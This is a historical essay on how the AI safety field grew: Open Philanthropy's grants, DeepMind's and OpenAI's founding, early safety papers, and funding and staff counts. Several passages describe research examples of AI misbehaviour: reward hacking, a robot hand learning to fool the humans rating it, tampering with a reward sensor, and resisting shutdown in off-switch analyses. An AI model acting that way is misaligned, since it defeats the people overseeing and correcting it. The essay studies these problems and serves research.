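Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007 to find charities with good evidence that their work helped people. In 2011 Cari Tuna, a former *Wall Street Journal* reporter, and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, started a foundation called Good Ventures. According to the Wikipedia article *Coefficient Giving*, the couple had promised to give away most of their money.

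That September GiveWell announced GiveWell Labs, a project to investigate causes that could not meet its usual standard of proof. The project grew into a partnership with Good Ventures and took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Its staff investigated and recommended grants, and Good Ventures supplied most of the money.

### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

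Karnofsky first heard the argument about AI in 2007, from people such as Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), he recalls that he could follow the basic logic but noticed that hardly anyone with relevant expertise agreed with it. He assumed that any important subject had experts, and that these experts had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to publish. By 2012 his best guess was that the counterargument was the difference between tools and agents.

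Karnofsky gave up this guess as he learned more about what AI researchers thought. He moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on machine learning. Their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the danger or afraid of looking unserious, and did not seem to have definite reasons for dismissing it. When he skimmed *Superintelligence* before its release, he expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it, because it resembled what the Singularity Institute had been saying for years. But Stuart Russell agreed with its central worry, and none of the critics Karnofsky read used his argument about tools. Reports from the Puerto Rico conference convinced him that researchers had no hidden counterarguments. He concluded that no academic field was responsible for the subject, so there were no experts to defer to.

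Developments in AI also weakened his case for tools. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding its actions, so it may produce agents more easily than tools. Deep learning produces systems whose reasoning is hard to inspect, whereas he had assumed in 2012 that programmers could usually make an AI's calculations transparent.

Karnofsky had good reason to stop assuming that experts had refuted the argument. But a lack of refutations does not show that the danger is large, and he had also changed his mind about the people making the argument. He had once distrusted any project that could not learn from quick feedback. After reading about the history of science and philanthropy, he came to think that people who relied mainly on reasoning had been right more often than he had expected. He also shared a house with Nick Beckstead, a colleague who had worked at FHI. He considered his social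 circle a minor influence, though such influences are hard to judge in oneself.

### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Open Philanthropy compared causes by their importance (how much was at stake), neglectedness (how little attention others gave the problem), and tractability (whether more money could achieve anything). It collected its first figures on AI in a 2015 report, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In May 2016, Karnofsky announced in an essay with the same main title that AI would be a major priority that year.

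On importance, Karnofsky wrote about "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He put the chance of its arrival within 20 years at 10% or more, and was much more confident that the chance was at least 1%. He worried about people misusing such AI and about accidents in which it pursued a badly specified goal. He thought a catastrophic accident was fairly unlikely because people would take precautions, but he gave no probability.

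Even a small chance of transformative AI arriving within 20 years would matter. Suppose the chance was 10%, and that the AI would then have a 1% chance of killing everyone. The overall chance of extinction would be one in a thousand. With about 7.4 billion people alive in 2016, that is roughly 7.4 million expected deaths, before counting future generations. If the chance of arrival was only 1%, the total would be 740,000. The 1% chance of extinction is made up for this example, and nobody had a reliable way to estimate it.

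The figures on neglectedness were firmer. MIRI had raised $1.24 million in 2014, FHI had a budget of about $1 million in 2013, and Musk's gift came to about $3.3 million a year over three years. Together these came to roughly $5.6 million a year, though FHI spent part of its budget on other subjects. Karnofsky had worried that the publicity around *Superintelligence* and Musk's gift would attract so many donors that the cause would no longer be neglected. But by 2016 Musk was concentrating on OpenAI, and Karnofsky knew of no other private donor giving similar amounts.

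Karnofsky's biggest doubt had been about tractability. Transformative AI might be more than a century away, in which case research on the systems of 2016 might be useless. The 2015 report had raised a related worry, that others would do the most important work later, once the danger was closer and easier to understand. Karnofsky answered that early research was more likely to be relevant if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and that this was the most urgent case to prepare for.

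He also thought researchers now had specific problems to work on. DeepMind had built a program that learned to play Atari games by treating the score as its reward. A more capable system, acting outside a game, might discover that it could alter the sensor that reports its reward, and then stop anyone from repairing the sensor. Tests could miss this, because the system might not discover how to do it until it knew a lot about the world. The problem was to design a system that pursues the real goal rather than the signal meant to measure it.

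Karnofsky added that even failed research could train people who would be useful later. This is plausible, but almost any research project trains somebody, so the argument makes the case for a grant hard to disprove.

### Did the field's size show an opportunity?

In June 2014 Karnofsky asked whether so few people worked on AI risk because of "justified confidence that action is not needed now" or because they had overlooked something useful. He suspected the latter. To check, his staff asked 35 AI researchers they did not know well for a conversation in early 2016, making a particular effort to reach sceptics, and held 25 conversations. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, and most of the researchers had not thought much about the subject.

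This supports Karnofsky's view that AI researchers had neglected the problem. But a few prominent researchers whom he expected to be highly sceptical declined to talk, and those who did talk knew they were speaking to a possible funder. For both reasons, the responses were probably more favourable than opinion in the profession as a whole.

The Future of Life Institute's competition also provided mixed evidence. The number of applicants showed that plenty of researchers would do this work if funded, but Open Philanthropy later had doubts about many of the winners. Karnofsky saw few grants that were ready to make in 2016, and said senior staff time was scarcer than money.

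Good proposals may have been scarce because researchers seldom prepare detailed plans for work that nobody funds, and their departments gave them little reason to take an interest. The shortage didn't mean the research was hopeless. The small field was therefore an opportunity for a donor willing to pay people for years before seeing results, though its size was little evidence of whether those results would make AI safer.

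### The grants from 2015 to 2020

*Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, an analysis of the grants database, found 107 grants for work on advanced AI. The amount awarded each year rose by about $9 million on average, but a linear trend explained only 40% of the variation because one very large grant could dominate a year's total. The table lists only some of the main awards, so its yearly totals are minimums.

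| Year | Recipients | Total of these awards |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute, $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| 2016 | Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, $5.6 million; MIRI, $0.5 million | $6.1 million |
| 2017 | OpenAI, $30 million; MIRI, $3.75 million | $33.8 million |
| 2018 | Fellowships for doctoral students, $1.1 million | $1.1 million |
| 2019 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, $55 million; fellowships, $2.3 million; MIRI, $2.1 million | $59.4 million |
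| 2020 | MIRI, $7.7 million; fellowships, $2.3 million | $10.0 million |

The table leaves out FHI's much larger 2018 grant, since FHI also worked on other subjects. It also exaggerates the swings between years, because recipients spent the biggest grants over several years. OpenAI's $30 million grant, for instance, was $10 million a year from 2017.

The largest award, $55 million, started the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists CSET among the grantees that Open Philanthropy hoped would give governments better advice about AI. Much of CSET's work concerned national security and competition between countries, so only part of the money paid for research on existential risk.

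### Thirty million dollars for OpenAI

OpenAI, a nonprofit research company trying to build advanced AI, approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy (2017) proposed a general grant instead, under which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week.

Open Philanthropy expected more benefit from its partnership with OpenAI than from how OpenAI used the money. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, a company that built advanced systems would probably have far more influence than an institute that only studied the risks. Such a company could also make safety research more respectable and give researchers better careers. Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI and DeepMind were the two best candidates for this role. It had disagreed with OpenAI's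 early emphasis on distributing AI widely, because some discoveries might need to stay secret, but it no longer knew of any clear disagreement.

Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It had relied heavily on its technical advisers to judge which companies were leading the field. Although it had also consulted other organisations and disclosed these relationships, the conflict of interest remained.

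In a critical blog post, *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) argued that the money could not have mattered much to OpenAI and that the real benefit to it was an endorsement. By his count, the grant was larger than Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. The earlier awards in the table total $7.3 million, which is consistent with his count.

A participant in the online discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* disputed the idea that Open Philanthropy had bought the seat. He recalled that Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, had invited Open Philanthropy to join in and would not have minded a refusal. If he was right, a smaller grant might have secured the same seat. The grant would also have done little to speed up OpenAI's work, though the claim that it had sped up that work later became the more serious complaint.

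In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, Karnofsky said the board seat had let Open Philanthropy help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early time. He acknowledged that some people thought OpenAI had done the world more harm than good. Open Philanthropy had planned to ask after three years whether the partnership had changed anything OpenAI did, but there is little public evidence on whether it did. A comment in the same online discussion pointed out that any one director's effect is hard to establish.

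Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after both Amodeis had left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, a competitor. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy and then at CSET, joined the board later that year. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, but he returned within days and she lost her seat. Open Philanthropy had been right that OpenAI might become extraordinarily important, but it seems to have overestimated how much control a nonprofit's directors would have over such a company.

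### Reliance on one donor

A funder as large as Open Philanthropy can shape a field unintentionally. In 2016 MIRI's director, Nate Soares, told Open Philanthropy that a budget of $3 million to $4 million would pay for nine core researchers and several assistants. The grant Open Philanthropy made after its review was too small for MIRI to reach that budget in the short run. Open Philanthropy's advisers also suspected that safety research would do best when closely connected to the most advanced AI work, a view that favoured companies such as OpenAI over independent institutes.

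Its money influenced careers as well. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists grants totalling $8.6 million for the five classes of doctoral fellows from 2018 to 2022. Open Philanthropy also paid for undergraduate scholarships and for a programme that trains new safety researchers. A student could therefore depend on the same funder from a first degree to a first job, and would have a reason to choose subjects it liked.

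Few people made these decisions. Open Philanthropy had designed its process to give great weight to the judgment of individual leaders and programme officers. Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, described himself as the programme officer in charge of the whole subject. Karnofsky thought that one of the best things a philanthropist could do was support people who deeply shared the philanthropist's values. That makes it easier to trust grantees but harder to notice shared mistakes. In 2016, he listed the danger of an "echo chamber" among his reservations.

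As precautions, Open Philanthropy consulted outside researchers and supported MIRI partly because MIRI disagreed with standard approaches. In 2017 it also said it was often hesitant to provide too large a share of any organisation's money. It was comfortable with its share of OpenAI's funding but admitted it was less comfortable with its share of other grantees' funding in the field, so this last precaution was weakest for the small institutes that most needed other donors.

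Its latest response has been to work with more donors. On 18 November 2025, Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) connects the new name with its work for many donors. By then it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion across all causes. Coefficient Giving (2025) reports that it directed over $100 million from other donors in 2024 and more than twice as much in 2025. But the two large joint funds it had already started focused on lead poisoning and economic growth, so these totals do not show how much its AI work relied on other donors.

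Open Philanthropy's grants for AI safety totaled roughly $46 million in 2023 and $64 million in 2024. Good Ventures' list of grants tagged "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" includes $863,143 to Princeton in September 2024 for a test of how well AI can do AI research, and $1.7 million to the University of Maryland the next month for a test of language models' cybersecurity abilities.

Coefficient Giving now lets other donors contribute to its AI fund. It also offers lists of possible grants to donors who would rather choose for themselves, although its staff still select what goes on the lists. A joint fund protects grantees if one donor loses interest, but it doesn't help researchers the staff turn down if the same staff choose the grants.

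## Research groups at Berkeley, DeepMind and OpenAI

At the end of 2016, companies building AI employed the equivalent of about five full-time researchers to make advanced systems safe, most of them at DeepMind in London. In August of that year, Stuart Russell had opened a centre for similar work at the University of California, Berkeley. Unlike most of MIRI's staff, these researchers worked with machine learning. One of their methods later helped to turn language models into ChatGPT.

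### DeepMind's first investors

Shane Legg worried about superintelligence before he co-founded DeepMind to build it. In 2008 he finished his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, under Marcus Hutter, who had devised the theoretical AI agent AIXI. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a history of DeepMind, told Ferriss in *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* that the company grew out of a talk Legg gave in 2009. Legg predicted superintelligence by about 2030 and warned that people might be unable to control it. When an audience member asked how to stop it, Legg repeated the question and giggled.

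Legg founded DeepMind in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman and Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy. In a LessWrong interview a year later, he called AI his number one risk, according to NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*. He gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2028. He guessed there was a 5% to 50% chance that it would wipe people out soon afterwards, and said nobody had a good estimate. He also doubted that anyone could work out how to make such a system safe before knowing how it would work. This doubt helps explain why someone worried about AI might start an AI company, though it is also a convenient belief for someone who wants to build AI.

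Hassabis spoke at the 2010 Singularity Summit about a neuroscience approach to building general AI, according to DeepMind's *Demis Hassabis*. There, Legg introduced him to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Peter Thiel, according to *Book Review*, a post about Mallaby's history on the blog Millicosm. Hassabis had spent a year preparing to meet Thiel, and he used a party at Thiel's house to talk with him about chess, according to Business Insider India's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023). Thiel met all three founders the next day and went on to invest about $2.25 million, nine times what he gave the Singularity Institute in the year to February 2011.

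Jaan Tallinn has said that he took no part in DeepMind's first funding round, although accounts of it often name him alongside Thiel. His investment fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. In August 2011 he told a conference in Copenhagen that he worried that machines cleverer than people would wipe us out, and that he wished more people would think about the risk. A blogger who heard him wrote in *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011) that it would have been good to have something intelligent to tell him. Tallinn was paying for research on the danger while he owned part of a company that might create it. As a shareholder he could press DeepMind to be careful, but he would also make money if it succeeded quickly.

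### The sale to Google and the start of OpenAI

By late 2012 Thiel thought DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream to invest in further, according to the LessWrong post *Book review*. Hassabis disliked raising money and decided to sell. Elon Musk tried to buy the company and Facebook offered more than Google, but Google won in January 2014 with a bid of over $500 million and the promise of enough computing power.

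Hassabis hoped that the best researchers would work in one team, so that nobody had to hurry. He also persuaded Google to accept a committee, which no longer exists, to oversee the safety of DeepMind's work. It met at Musk's company SpaceX, and the guests included Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman. Both men then backed a rival, OpenAI, and Mallaby writes that they used what they had heard at the meeting to "double-cross" Hassabis.

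Musk, Sam Altman and several others announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit, with pledges of $1 billion. Musk did not trust Google with such a powerful technology. His distrust may have been reasonable, but the new organization ended any hope of a single careful project. An extra team makes disaster more likely in the model of an AI race that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had published two years earlier.

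### The first safety teams

DeepMind's safety research began with a few people around Legg. In June 2016 one of its researchers, Laurent Orseau, published *Safely Interruptible Agents* with Stuart Armstrong of FHI. They imagined a robot that can sort boxes indoors or earn a larger reward by fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person switches the robot off and carries it in. The robot loses its reward on those days, so it may learn to stay indoors even when the weather is fine.

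Orseau and Armstrong showed that whether interruptions distort what a robot learns depends on its learning method. Q-learning, a common method, judges each action by the best that could follow it, so in the long run interruptions do not distort its estimates. Another method, Sarsa, judges each action by what actually followed, including interruptions, and needs a small correction. The result did not solve Omohundro's off-switch problem, because it did not address whether a clever robot would plan to prevent interruptions. But it applied to methods that programmers already used.

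Jan Leike, who had been at FHI, and Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, joined DeepMind later that year. AI Impacts estimated that the company had the equivalent of three or four people working full-time on technical safety at the end of 2016, most of whom had just arrived. It put OpenAI and Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, at between 0.5 and 1.5. These figures came from conversations, and DeepMind did not confirm them.

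Dario Amodei moved from Google Brain to OpenAI in mid-2016 and led its safety research. Paul Christiano had joined him by March 2017, when Open Philanthropy made a large grant to OpenAI.

### Five problems and a cleaning robot

Amodei and Christiano had already written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with Christopher Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, John Schulman and Dan Mané. All of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers from its review of MIRI that year were among the six. Amodei and Steinhardt had told Yudkowsky in 2013 that a description in plain English would be enough to interest academics, and the paper put that advice into practice. It describes five ways in which a cleaning robot could go wrong:

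- **Side effects:** it knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean.
- **Reward hacking:** it earns points for seeing no mess, so it covers its camera.
- **Scalable oversight:** it should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a lost phone, and its owner has no time to check every object.
- **Safe exploration:** it tries out new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
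- **Distributional shift:** it learned to clean in an office, and its habits are dangerous in a factory.

Side effects show how such a problem becomes a research question. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for carrying a box across a room and loses one for every second it takes. The straight route takes three seconds but breaks a vase, and the way around it takes five. The robot takes the straight route because it scores 7 points instead of 5.

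The designers could subtract 5 points for a broken vase, but they could never list everything in the room that the robot should leave alone. With a general penalty for changing the room, they wouldn't need a list. But if they measure change from how the room looked at the start, the robot has a reason to stop anyone else from moving things. They could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, though if the robot is already holding a heavy box, "doing nothing" might mean dropping it. Nobody had a complete answer in 2016, but a student could program and test each version.

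*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by a team at DeepMind, presented eight very simple computer games. In one, a box is in the way, and taking the shortest route to the goal pushes it into a corner, where it stays stuck. The visible score rewards only speed, while a hidden score also subtracts points if the box gets stuck. Two standard learning programs did well on the visible score and badly on the hidden one. This was unsurprising because the programs had no access to the hidden score, but the game gave researchers a way to compare new methods.

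*Concrete Problems* made it possible to work on safety without having an opinion about extinction. Amodei and his colleagues wrote that people could discuss accidents usefully without invoking extreme scenarios. MIRI had hoped that exact mathematics would have the same effect, but far more researchers could train neural networks than could work on problems in mathematical logic, such as the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem.

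The list also left out deliberate deception. A cleaning robot that covers its camera has found a flaw in how it is scored, but it has not understood what its owners want and set out to deceive them, as a system would in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Progress on the five problems could therefore make ordinary robots safer without showing how to control a superintelligence. The new approach also did not become dominant at once. In early 2017, AI Impacts still considered MIRI's agenda the largest coherent research project in the field, and wanted more senior AI researchers to lead work on the new problems.

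### The Berkeley centre and the off switch

Russell explained the danger in terms familiar to other computer scientists. In a passage reproduced in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk*, he wrote that the main concern was "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions", not consciousness. The rest of his argument, about imperfect goals and self-preservation, was much the same as Bostrom's and Omohundro's.

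Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI opened with a grant of $5,555,550 from Open Philanthropy and smaller sums from the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute. The roboticists Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, both at Berkeley, joined the center, as did researchers at Cornell and Michigan. A doctoral student could now work on advanced AI risk in one of the world's best computer science departments, with a supervisor and the prospect of a normal career, both of which CSER had struggled to offer.

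The centre's main idea was to build machines that are uncertain about what people want, whereas engineers usually give a machine a fixed goal. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a Berkeley student, worked with Russell, Abbeel and Dragan on a setup in which a person and a robot both aim to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows what these are. The robot has to learn them from what the person does.

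*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) argued that a robot unsure what its owner wants would have a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose a robot is considering an action that it thinks has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 40% chance of losing 10. If it acts at once, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points. If it switches itself off, it gets 0. But it can also propose the action and wait. An owner who knows which case is true will allow the good action and switch the robot off before the bad one, so by leaving the off switch working, the robot can expect 0.6 × 10 = 6 points, more than from either of the other options.

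The robot gains from waiting only because it is unsure whether the action is good. The gain also depends on how often the owner makes mistakes. If the owner chooses wrongly a fraction *p* of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 10*p* points, which is better than acting at once only while *p* is below 40%. A robot that is 95% sure the action is good should wait only if the owner errs less than 5% of the time.

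Ryan Carey, who was then working with MIRI, argued in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) that a robot with a mistaken model of human preferences may become confidently wrong, for instance if its programmers left the true preferences out of the possibilities it considers. It would then treat an order to shut down as an error. Russell's approach therefore requires programmers to specify a wide enough range of goals instead of the single right one. This is probably easier, but they could still fail at it without noticing.

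### Teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip

In June 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind published a joint paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike, Tom Brown, Miljan Martic, Legg and Amodei. They wanted to train a program on tasks that people can recognise but can't easily write a score for. Their best-known example was a backflip by a simulated robot shaped like a single leg.

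The robot began by moving at random. A person watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. A neural network, called the reward model, learned to score each moment of a clip so that the clips the person chose tended to have higher totals. If one clip's scores total 2 and another's total 1, the model predicts a roughly 73% chance that the person will prefer the first. If the person chooses the second, training adjusts the scores to raise the predicted probability of that choice. Meanwhile, the robot practised movements that the model scored highly, and its new attempts supplied more clips.

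The robot learned to do one backflip after another, landing upright each time, from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. On a set of standard simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match a program trained on the true score. Results on Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. The program did well at a driving game because people rewarded any progress at overtaking, but it never got past the first level of Q*bert, a game of hopping between cubes.

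The method can also teach a program to fool the person watching. In another test, OpenAI tried to train a robot hand to grasp an object. Because people rewarded what looked like success on camera, the hand learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei suggested a way around this in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, each pointing out the other's mistakes, and a person decides which one wins. The three researchers tested a simple version on handwritten digits, with a small program as the judge. The debaters revealed six pixels of a digit between them, and the judge got 89% of the digits right, compared with 59% from six random pixels. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether an honest debater would also beat a very persuasive liar in front of a human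 judge.

The comparison method became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 2019 OpenAI began applying it to language models, with people comparing written answers instead of video clips. In an experiment published in early 2022, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size. OpenAI trained ChatGPT by the same method and released it in November 2022.

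### Who moved

Several of the people behind this work had connections with the older institutes, and others followed them into companies over the next few years.

| Researcher | Earlier connection | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Viktoriya Krakovna | Co-founder of the Future of Life Institute | DeepMind, 2016 |
| Jan Leike | FHI | DeepMind, 2016; OpenAI, 2021 |
| Paul Christiano | Associate of MIRI | OpenAI, by 2017 |
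| Miles Brundage | FHI | OpenAI, 2018 |
| Rohin Shah | Doctoral student at Russell's centre | DeepMind, 2020 |
| Allan Dafoe | Head of FHI's governance programme | DeepMind, 2021 |
| Evan Hubinger | MIRI | Anthropic, 2023 |

The first three moves in the table were smaller losses for the institutes than they might appear. Krakovna had been a volunteer, Christiano was never on MIRI's research staff, and Leike had spent only a short time at FHI. Losing Brundage, Dafoe and Hubinger was more serious, because the institutes had employed them for longer. Shah's move looks like an ordinary step from a doctorate to a job.

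According to Timelines Wiki, Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues in late 2020 or early 2021 and started Anthropic, while Christiano left at about the same time to found the Alignment Research Center, an independent non-profit. Dario Amodei and Christiano had led OpenAI's early safety work.

### Did the companies strengthen the field?

The backflip experiment is the best argument for safety researchers moving to companies. It needed people who could train neural networks, a lot of computing power, and colleagues who worked on such systems every day. MIRI and FHI had little of this. Inside a company, researchers could also try their methods on its newest models and persuade the people building them to use the results.

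AI Impacts assumed that each company researcher cost about $300,000 a year, including computing. It warned that someone who left a poorly funded non-profit for OpenAI might cost ten times as much without producing ten times the work. It also allowed that the same person might be ten times more valuable at DeepMind, but nobody had measured either effect.

A company can also change its priorities. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a new team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, that would work on controlling superintelligence. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike complained publicly that safety had come second to products. OpenAI had also been asking departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing their shares. It dropped the practice that month after journalists reported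 it. Institute staff depend on donors but are able to say publicly that a company should stop.

The most serious charge is that people who feared advanced AI helped to hasten its development. *The end is nigh*, in The Spectator, reports that Altman called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky had already helped DeepMind find its first funder, Peter Thiel. That introduction probably mattered, because the closest Hassabis had previously come to a serious investor was an eccentric financier, according to the passage of Mallaby's book that Ferriss read out. But Google and others were competing for neural network researchers soon after AlexNet's victory in 2012, so a large effort would have existed without DeepMind, though perhaps not one aimed so openly at general AI.

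Human feedback may also have sped up AI development, since it made language models much more useful to the public. Christiano defended the research in a 2023 essay, arguing that somebody else would soon have developed such a simple method and that harder safety research had to build on it. He is probably right that others would have found it, although he was judging his own work. His argument does not cover the effect of founding more companies. Mallaby reports that OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic, which safety researchers had started, was about to release something similar. He leans towards thinking a race was inevitable anyway. *Book review* doubts this and argues that Musk and Altman started the race for their own reasons.

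## Growth in money, people and papers since 2014

Spending on risks from advanced AI nearly quadrupled between 2014 and 2016, from about $1.75 million a year to $6.6 million. By September 2025 the field had the equivalent of roughly 1,100 full-time staff, according to the most detailed count available. Nobody has measured the field's size consistently over the whole period, so estimates of its growth rate depend heavily on the source.

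### Spending from 2014 to 2017

The best early figures come from Seb Farquhar's survey of budgets, which AI Impacts published in February 2017. It covered self-described AI safety projects and others that people in the field pointed out to him. If an organisation also worked on other subjects, he estimated the relevant share of its budget from its list of projects. He tried to count money in the year it was spent, which was often later than the year of the grant.

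| Type of work ($ million) | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research at non-profits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| Technical research at companies | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Technical research at universities | 0 | 0 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| AI strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Ethics and outreach | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 1.26 |
| Rationality training | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
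| **Total** | **1.75** | **3.28** | **6.56** | **10.5** |

Spending rose by 87% in 2015 and doubled in 2016, and Farquhar expected it to rise by 60% in 2017. He called that forecast a very loose guess, and its parts add up to about $0.4 million less than its total. The forecast also includes about $1 million for the Center for Applied Rationality. Farquhar counted none of the center's budget in 2015, although it spent $920,000 that year. Without the center, the forecast growth drops to about 45%.

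Technical research received 54% of the money in 2014 and 71% in 2016. Farquhar wrote that strategy budgets had grown by only about 20% in 2016, but his figures show growth of 61%. Technical spending grew faster in either case, and he suspected this was because it is harder to say what training a strategy researcher needs than a technical researcher. He suggested that a university might set up a master's or doctoral course.

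The company figures are the weakest part of the series, because Farquhar guessed from conversations how much time went into safety and then counted $300,000 for each full-time researcher. For OpenAI in 2016 he guessed one full-time and one half-time researcher, or $450,000. He also entered $150,000 for OpenAI in 2015, although its founders announced it only that December. DeepMind's $1 million for 2016 would pay for more than three researchers for the whole year, but most of the researchers arrived near the end of the year, so the true figure could easily be several hundred thousand dollars lower.

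Farquhar also claimed that more than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes in 2016, but his data contain 45 programmes at 30 to 35 organisations, many of them single professors with a grant from the Future of Life Institute.

Spending grew faster than the number of people because companies paid high salaries. If everyone outside the companies cost $100,000 a year, the spending in Farquhar's figures would have paid for about 18 people in 2014, 28 in 2015 and 55 in 2016. The number of people would have tripled while spending rose 3.7 times. These totals include administrators and rely on a guess about costs. But the 2015 total fits the recollection of someone who was around at the time and thought that at most 30 people were doing research on existential risk from AI.

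### Money after 2017

Farquhar's forecast was out of date within weeks, because in March 2017 Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $10 million a year. That was nearly as much as his total for the whole field, though OpenAI could spend the money on whatever it liked.

80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice to people who want to do good, has published its own rough estimates. Its *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016) put total funding for research on the risks of superintelligence at "well under $10 million a year", which agrees with Farquhar. Its *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (2022) estimated that about $50 million went into reducing the worst risks from AI in 2020, nearly five times Farquhar's forecast for 2017.

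Stephen McAleese, who has also counted the field's staff, added up the main funders' grants for 2024 and got a total of $111 million, 57% of it from Open Philanthropy. He counted only research aimed at reducing risks from very advanced AI and left out work on subjects such as privacy and fairness. He may have counted some money twice, because Open Philanthropy helped fund the US National Science Foundation's safety programme, which he lists separately.

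McAleese's total for 2024 also leaves out what most companies spent on their own staff. In an earlier version of the same work, he estimated this at $32 million a year (range $19 million to $54 million) for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the smaller company Conjecture. He multiplied the size of each safety team by a typical salary, then doubled the result to cover offices, computing and other costs.

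Funding grew from Farquhar's figure of $1.75 million in 2014 to McAleese's $111 million in 2024, a 63-fold increase, or about 51% a year. The comparison is only approximate because Farquhar counted spending and McAleese counted grants. But even if the 2024 figure were double the true amount, growth would still have averaged 41% a year.

### Two counts of staff

McAleese first estimated the number of people in the field in 2022. He listed the organisations he knew of and guessed how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) each one employed from its staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications. His estimate was about 300 people in technical research and 100 in strategy, governance and similar work. It was very uncertain, since his figures for each organisation added up to 363, but the low estimates added up to 140 and the high ones to 761.

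In September 2025 he repeated the exercise with a longer list. He found 604 FTEs at 67 active technical organisations and 500 at 49 non-technical ones, a total of about 1,100. He estimated that the largest technical teams were at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, with 50 FTEs, and at Anthropic, with 40. He also fitted a curve to the technical organisations from 2010 to 2025, and concluded that their number had grown by 24% a year and their staff by 21%.

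The total for 2025 is useful, but the 21% is almost certainly too low because McAleese didn't have staff figures for earlier years. In 2022 he had assumed that each organisation grew steadily from no staff at its founding to its size that year. In 2025 he made the simpler assumption that each one had always been as large as it was then.

Ten of the technical groups on his 2025 list have founding dates of 2016 or earlier, and their staff on that list total 108, which reproduces the effect. A reader had noticed that the new series showed more than 100 technical researchers in 2016, whereas the old one had shown fewer than 50. McAleese confirmed the reason and agreed that his figure for 2015, about 50, was too high. He gave the example of DeepMind, which has 30 safety researchers in his series from 2010, the year the company was founded.

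Farquhar's information about the end of 2016 is much better because he asked people at the time. His counts for DeepMind, MIRI, OpenAI and Google Brain add up to about 12 researchers, and the $1.2 million for university research would pay for perhaps a dozen more. The total of about 25 is roughly a quarter of the 108 in McAleese's series. The series is off by an even larger factor for 2012, when it has about 50 technical researchers but a count by name gives the equivalent of three at most.

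McAleese's older assumption works better. Applied to his 2022 list, it also gives about 25 technical researchers for 2016. The agreement is partly luck, because this method overcounts researchers at DeepMind and MIRI and counts none at universities.

If the field had 25 technical researchers at the end of 2016 and 604 in September 2025, it grew by about 44% a year, twice as fast as McAleese's curve suggests. Part of that growth may come from a broader definition of safety research. But the 2016 figure would have to be four times as high to bring the rate down to McAleese's.

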